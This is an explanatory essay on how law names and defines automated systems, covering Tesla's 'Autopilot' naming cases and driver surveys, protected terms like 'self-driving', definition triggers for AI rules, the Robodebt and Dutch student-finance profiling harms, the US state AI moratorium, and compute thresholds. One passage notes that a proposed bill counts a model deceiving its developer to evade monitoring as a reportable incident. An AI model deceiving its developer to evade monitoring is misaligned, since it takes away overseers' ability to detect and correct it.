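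A California jury might have considered the name "Autopilot" in a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. He died in February 2023 when a Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph, some 12 minutes after he switched Autopilot on. Tesla blamed the driver for ignoring the manual and the warnings in the car. The judge found the name "plausibly misleading" and allowed a trial. That is a low standard, and meeting it meant only that the family had enough of a case to continue. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

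### What drivers infer from a name

Tesla's objection that nobody proved confusion is partly a question for surveys, and several exist.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Teoh, Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 2020 | More than 2,000 drivers, asked about the names of five level 2 systems | 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot"; 33% or fewer thought so for each other name |
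| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020 | 90 people, briefed on one system under one of two invented names | 42% of those given "AutonoDrive" thought the name oversold the system, against 11% for "DriveAssist" |
| Alexandra Mueller and colleagues, IIHS, 2022 | About 600 regular users of three systems | 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating the car as self-driving |

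Teoh didn't tell people which company made each system, but "Autopilot" was already famous. Some respondents were probably drawing on news reports about Tesla, so the name alone can't explain the whole 15-point gap. Teoh also found that 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. That is a small share of drivers, but it includes the people most likely to cause a serious crash.

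The AAA Foundation invented the names it tested, so participants wouldn't already have opinions about them. But the people who heard "AutonoDrive" also heard more about what the system could do, while the "DriveAssist" group heard more about its limits. The experiment therefore compared two sales pitches, one more cautious than the other. This is closer to how people encounter these products, but it can't isolate the effect of the name.

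Mueller's results suggest that a feature's name alone doesn't determine how drivers understand it. "Super Cruise" sounds like better cruise control, yet its users were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving. General Motors designed and advertised the system for hands-free use on mapped motorways, and a camera checks where the driver is looking. Design and advertising evidently shape people's beliefs too, and a modest name can't undo their effect.

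Tesla's own evidence in the California case is consistent with the surveys. According to Electrek, which is sharply critical of the company, Tesla's polling expert found that the names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. That is a large share for a feature that needs constant supervision.

These studies record what people believe or are willing to say, not crashes. A driver who thinks hands-off driving is safe may still keep both hands on the wheel because the car beeps. Comparing crash rates between brands wouldn't show whether names affect safety, since the cars, roads and owners also differ. Comparing Tesla's system under its American and new European names has a similar problem, because the version that Dutch regulators approved is more restricted than the American one. A carmaker could test this properly by randomly assigning different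 names to owners of the same software and measuring how long they look away from the road. Until someone does, the claim that a name causes crashes is plausible but unproven.

### Three ways to regulate the name

In March 2025 three students died in China when a Xiaomi car crashed on a motorway shortly after its assistance feature had been steering. On 16 April China's industry ministry called in dozens of carmakers and suppliers and told them not to use terms such as "automatic driving", "autonomous driving" and "intelligent driving" in advertising for level 2 features, but to call the features "combined driver assistance" instead. The ministry could refer to a 2021 national standard whose levels closely follow SAE's. Tesla had already changed the Chinese name of FSD to "intelligent assisted driving" in March.

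Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can list terms that companies may use only for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. In 2025 the government consulted on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". A vehicle qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can do this, which could cover misleading names that aren't on the list. The full scheme is due in the second half of 2027. A TechRadar headline, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*, suggests that Tesla's new name also applies in the UK, so the company may have dropped the old one there before the list takes effect.

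The United States mostly relies on deception law, which requires an agency or a customer to show that particular advertising misleads. California added a more specific rule in 2023, which forbids makers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial-automation feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. A judge still has to decide what a reasonable person would think.

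| | China | UK, once the list is in force | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator has to show | The advertisement uses a restricted term | A company used a listed term for an unauthorised vehicle, or was likely to confuse users | The advertisement misleads |
| "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Barred | Barred if the list includes "self-driving" | Permitted so far |
| "Autopilot" | Depends on the Chinese translation | Depends on the list, or on proof of likely confusion | Dropped after the DMV's finding |
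| "Super Cruise" | No restricted term | No obvious listed term | Permitted unless the marketing misleads |
| Main weakness | Sellers can invent new terms | Ministers have to keep the list current | Cases take years |

A list of reserved words is faster to enforce because nobody has to argue about whether a name is confusing. It also gives carmakers clear notice, whereas Tesla could complain that California had tolerated its names for years. But a list can ban honest uses, such as a company writing "this car is not self-driving", so the rule has to consider what the word claims as well as whether it appears.

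A list also misses names its drafters didn't anticipate. "Super Cruise" would pass in all three places, although its users were the most inclined to treat the car as self-driving. The UK's second offence and California's general rule are more useful than a list for such names.

It's too early to call protected terms a success. China's restrictions changed advertising within weeks, but a new name on a website isn't evidence that drivers watch the road more closely. The UK's list isn't yet in force. Europe's approval process got Tesla to change the feature's name without restrictions like China's or a list like the UK's, because the company needed regulators' permission to sell the feature.

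### Whether other products could have protected terms

A government can reserve the term "self-driving" because officials can work out which cars qualify. The levels of driving automation had been public for a decade when the UK passed its Act. The dividing line is whether a person has to watch, and it is the same for a car with hand-written rules and a car with a neural network. The levels may also explain why the California judge treated the two names differently. A feature that needs constant supervision is plainly not "full self-driving", while "autopilot" isn't one of the levels and has an old, modest meaning in aviation.

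There is no such scale for "AI-powered", so if a government reserved the phrase for certain systems, officials would again argue over whether a fitted regression such as system B counts.

"Autonomous agent" is a better candidate for a scale like SAE's. For system D, which switches customers to cheaper phone contracts, the levels could depend on who approves each payment, who has to notice a mistake and who pays for it. An agent that asks before every payment would resemble level 2, because the customer is still checking its work. A seller could call it "autonomous" only if customers could safely stop checking. No scale for agents has the standing of SAE's, and a vendor that wrote its own would probably put its product near the top.

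Carmakers and suppliers stretch even a public scale, advertising "L2+" and "L2.9" although SAE has no level between 2 and 3. Both terms suggest that a car has almost reached level 3, but the driver has the same duty as at level 2. Level numbers also mean different things in different industries. The European aviation regulator's Level 3 includes operations with no human user present, whereas a level 3 car needs a driver who can take over. A buyer who sees a level in a brochure should ask which scale it comes from, who has to notice when the product goes wrong, and how many seconds that person will have to react.

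## Writing a definition that holds when vocabulary changes

Car regulators could borrow a scale that engineers had already agreed on, but someone drafting a rule about hiring tools or benefits software usually has to write their own definition of what the rule covers. They can base it on the software's techniques, its capabilities, its effect on decisions, the fields where people use it, the computing power used to develop it, or the job it does regardless of method.

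### Six kinds of trigger

The sample wordings below are simplified, and the table applies each to the four test systems.

| Trigger and sample wording | A: billing program | B: fraud score | C: applicant ranking | D: customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: "uses machine learning or statistical modelling" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability: "infers from its input how to generate outputs" | No, as the EU applies it | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
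| Effect: "more than a trivial factor in a decision about a person" | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Use: "serves recruitment, credit or public benefits" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing: "took more than 10^26 operations to train" | No | No | No | Its language model might |
| Role: "works out what people pay, receive or are offered, or whom to investigate" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A definition that lists techniques is clear until somebody invents a new technique. The EU abandoned its list after industry objected that it covered too much ordinary software.

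A definition that describes a capability needs no such updating, but people argue over the verb, which is why B is disputed. Sun and colleagues cite Tomić and Štimac's proposal to define an AI system by parts an inspector can look for: a decision model, data and an interface. That is more practical than looking for "inference". But A also has data and an interface, so its owner would still argue over whether a tariff formula is a decision model.

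A trigger based on effect applies regardless of the method a tool uses. It is doubtful whether it covers A, because a bill sets what the customer owes without anyone deciding anything, or D, because D makes decisions for its customer rather than about them. Another difficulty is that the organisation using the tool holds most of the evidence about its effect.

A list of uses is the easiest to read, but it covers only the fields that legislators thought of. This list omits phone contracts, so it doesn't cover D.

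A role-based duty covers all four systems. It also covers shop tills and parking meters, so its requirements have to be light or compliance will cost far more than it's worth. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a guide for state legislators, notes that automated decision-making tools range from spreadsheet formulas to machine learning, and warns that very general definitions cover systems that don't affect people or make significant decisions.

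### Fixed rules that did serious harm

The best argument for ignoring method in a definition is that simple rules have done great damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings claimants reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual totals. When the two didn't match, the program asked the person to explain. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, it divided the annual total by 26 and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight.

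Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150. She earns nothing while claiming, so the correct total is 13 × 550 = A$7,150. The program averages her A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 each. At that income her benefit would have been 550 − 0.5 × 850 = A$125, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and claims back 13 × 425 = A$5,525 that she doesn't owe.

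The arithmetic is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but many benefit claimants have uneven earnings. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt's averaging was no more complex than system A. It would fall outside the EU's definition of AI, and US federal agencies wouldn't have to list it. A better definition might not have stopped it, since officials went ahead despite legal advice that averaging needed a change in the law. But a duty to check a few hundred debts against real payslips would have exposed the error.

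From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a hand-written profile to find students who claimed a grant by pretending to live away from their parents. Students scored more points if they were in vocational education, were younger, or lived close to their parents (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more meant high risk. Staff then followed instructions on whom to investigate.

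DUO had no data on students' origins, so the audit used a clustering program to split the students into groups whose high-risk rates differed as much as possible. The auditors then used totals from the national statistics office to estimate the origins of the students in each group. These are the results for 2014.

| Group | Students | Marked high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
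|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly in vocational education, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last group made up 16% of the students but about two-fifths of those marked high risk. None of the rules mentioned origin, but together they worked as a rough substitute for it.

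The audit measured which students the profile flagged, not whether they were breaking the rules, which was known only for the 3,179 students DUO had checked by hand. EU law allows a neutral rule with unequal effects if it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim, but Holstege and colleagues report that the profile lacked justification. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. More than 350,000 students had received a score.

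Discrimination law covered the profile throughout, yet the problem went unnoticed for more than ten years. A ban wasn't enough without someone responsible for checking the profile. Holstege and colleagues list the EU AI Act among the laws that prohibit this kind of profiling, but that is doubtful because the Act excludes rules defined only by people. A testing duty that applied only to "AI" would probably not have covered the profile.

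### What a rule for all software misses

Learned systems do have risks of their own. DUO's profile had only 160 combinations of education, age and distance, so an auditor could print every score on a few pages, which nobody can do for C. A general duty to publish the rules would work well for DUO's profile but be useless for C. C can also get worse without any change to its software, as the press camera could when workers wore new gloves.

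Some risks have no equivalent in ordinary software. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest AI models, would require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this. A law for all software would have no reason to include such incidents, because software such as a tariff table can't deceive its developer.

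The two arguments are compatible. The harms from fixed rules are a reason to decide whether a tool needs checking without regard to its method, while the special risks of learned systems are a reason to consider the method when choosing what to check.

### A broad definition that would have removed protections

A broad definition is protective only in a law that imposes duties. On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget package that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The ban covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* quotes the definition of the last term, which included any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output to "materially influence or replace human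 decision making".

This is nearly the definition California uses for its state inventory, but without the list of everyday tools that *Government Code section 11546.45.5* excludes. Broad wording required California agencies to report more systems, whereas in the House bill it would block more state laws.

In Hendrix (2025), *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, a collection of short comments, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the moratorium's definition covered even software that schedules meetings or shipments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* claims that the ban covered "nearly all software-based products and services". It gives the opponents' view, though the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, backed the moratorium. In one of its examples, a lender might escape a state limit on interest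 rates by setting its rates with an algorithm.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write the text, responded that it had specific exemptions for broadly based rules (Privacy Daily, *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims*, 2025). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another defender, concedes in Hendrix that its definition of AI arguably includes advanced spreadsheets. He had criticised similar wording in laws that impose duties, but thinks it matters less here because officials only have to ask whether a state law singles out AI.

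That test would have been workable, but the bill instead barred any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" these systems, as DLA Piper quotes it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that a law can regulate something without singling it out, as speed limits regulate both cars and bicycles.

The exemption had two drafting faults. It joined its conditions with "and", so a law apparently had to meet all of them, including that its main purpose was to help people use AI. Few civil-rights laws would qualify. It also exempted a general law only if that law treated AI the same way as other systems with "comparable functions". The Senate paper argues that a definition this wide leaves no other systems to compare. That is overstated, because a fixed-rule program like A could still serve as the comparison for some tasks, but no comparable older software exists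 for deepfakes.

The drafters probably meant to spare general laws, but a court would have started from the text. Even Chilson's narrower test would have covered many state provisions. According to IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws had provisions that apply only to automated decision-making.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

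Pre-emption is the power of federal law to override state law. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Several narrower attempts at pre-emption have followed.

| Date | Step | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
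| March 2026 | White House framework | Recommends that Congress pass a national standard |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Would bar state laws on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Argues that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas |

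Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the June draft, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) confirms that none of the main attempts to override state laws had become law by the end of November. State laws therefore still apply unless a court blocks them.

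The FRONTIER Act's clause is much narrower than the moratorium. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as overriding only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models. General laws, rules for organisations that use AI, child-protection laws and states' own purchasing rules would survive, and New York City's hiring law almost certainly would too.

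In November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Courts would have to interpret "more protective". A state law might require faster incident reports from fewer companies, and it isn't obvious whether that would qualify. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

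The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Those counts depend on what the association treats as an AI bill. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

### Computing thresholds

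The state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets use a numerical threshold to determine when they apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

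New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models that developers distil from a frontier model by training on its outputs. Later amendments brought the act close to California's, so older summaries can be misleading.

A developer can calculate its total before training starts. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) and each token (piece of text):

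operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters that trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. California and the FRONTIER Act also count later fine-tuning. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

A regulator can check the number of operations from the hardware. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach the 10^26 threshold after ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Invoices and electricity records would show roughly how long the chips ran, but no such records could show whether a program "infers".

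But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a proxy for what the model can do, and the connection weakens over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using an eighth of the computing, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and stay well below the law's threshold.

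The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it. Oddly, the official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. Raising it makes sense if computing gets so cheap that harmless models exceed it, and a one-way power also stops an agency from extending its own reach to small companies. However, only Congress could extend the Act to cover a small but dangerous model. The drafting also needs work, because the power to raise the threshold refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22.

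A computing threshold is also the wrong trigger for rules about harm from a particular product. If D cancels the wrong contract, the customer's complaint is with the company that sells D, which probably licensed its language model from another company. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added led the model to produce the material.

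### Recording a "no"

Even a well-written trigger depends on who applies it. Self-classification is tolerable if outsiders can see an organisation's "no" and somebody can overturn it.

When the California Department of Technology published its empty inventory, it also listed every agency it had surveyed, but the list didn't show whether anyone at the corrections department had considered COMPAS, its scoring tool for prisoners. A record of each system that an agency considered and rejected would have been much more useful.

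The EU AI Act has part of such a rule. A provider that decides a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to a regulator on request. The regulator can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties. The 2024 text also requires the provider to enter the system in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement in 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the amended text.

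The rule applies only to a system that the provider accepts is AI. A company that decides its credit score is "statistics" doesn't have to record anything, even though the dispute over regression is about whether it counts as AI. To close this gap, a drafter has to require a record from anyone whose software does a listed job, including those who believe it isn't AI.

Affected people need a way to challenge the answer. A rejected applicant can't prove how a recruiter weighed a score, but could ask a regulator to review a published "no". If the regulator must reply with reasons, it can't ignore such requests, but it will need enough staff to answer them.

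Guidance changes too, and it would be unfair to hold a company to an interpretation that didn't exist when it made its decision. The FRONTIER Act offers a good model. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. For definitions in words, a record should name the version of the guidance it relied on, so that a reviewer knows which "no" answers to reopen.

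Finally, the law needs a default for doubtful cases. The US budget office tells agencies to list a system when in doubt. Listing takes little work, but the same default would be harsh if it led to an expensive audit. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but lets the company argue otherwise. The company already has the relevant evidence, and this rule makes it responsible for producing it.

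### A sample clause and its weaknesses

The following clause combines a role-based trigger with these procedures:

> This Act applies to software, whatever its method, if an organisation uses its output to decide what a person pays, receives or is offered, or whom to investigate. An organisation that uses software to process records about such people, and concludes that this definition does not cover the software, must write down why and publish its conclusion. Without that record, the Act applies. The organisation must have evidence that the software works correctly. If anyone set part of the software's behaviour by fitting it to data, the evidence must include tests on new cases.

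The definition covers B and C, and their vendors can't avoid it by changing the label. "Fitting it to data" describes what somebody did to B, whether they call the result statistics or AI.

The definition also covers A and every shop till. Exempting prices the customer has agreed to would exclude most of these, but it would also exclude a disputed termination fee in the small print of a phone contract. It may be better to keep A in the definition and make its requirements light, since testing the tariff table is quick.

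Section 1 has no word like "substantially", so an employer can't avoid it by changing how much weight a ranking officially carries. But without such a word, the Act also covers a manager who looks up one applicant in a search engine. Section 2 is even broader and covers email programs, because they process records about people. The drafter could follow the US budget office and let organisations report common tools in a single entry.

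The clause handles D badly because D's customer isn't an organisation, and D's seller will argue that the customer is the one using the output. Stretching section 1 to cover agents would make it vaguer for everyone else. A separate rule on who must approve a payment and who bears the loss from a mistake would be clearer.

The worst flaw is in section 3, which would not have required DUO or Robodebt's owners to test their programs on real cases. As far as the published descriptions show, nobody fitted either program to data, so DUO could have complied by showing that its program added up the points correctly, and Robodebt's owners by showing that theirs divided by 26. The drafter should require every organisation, whatever its method, to compare a sample of results with the facts and to check whether some groups do much worse than others. An organisation that holds no data on ethnicity could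 start with clustering, as the Dutch auditors did. Software fitted to data would need further tests, such as checking whether its accuracy falls over time.

Even the improved clause would be hard to apply to software written by other software. Suppose an agency asks a language model to write benefits software, and the model chooses an income threshold that no official reads. The finished program is a short list of fixed rules. No person defined the threshold and nobody fitted the program to data, so definitions that divide software into hand-written and learned don't clearly classify it. Section 1 would still cover the program because it calculates what people receive. The clause should state in advance whether "part of its behaviour" includes a number that came from a trained model, because that would determine whether the program needs the extra tests for learned software.
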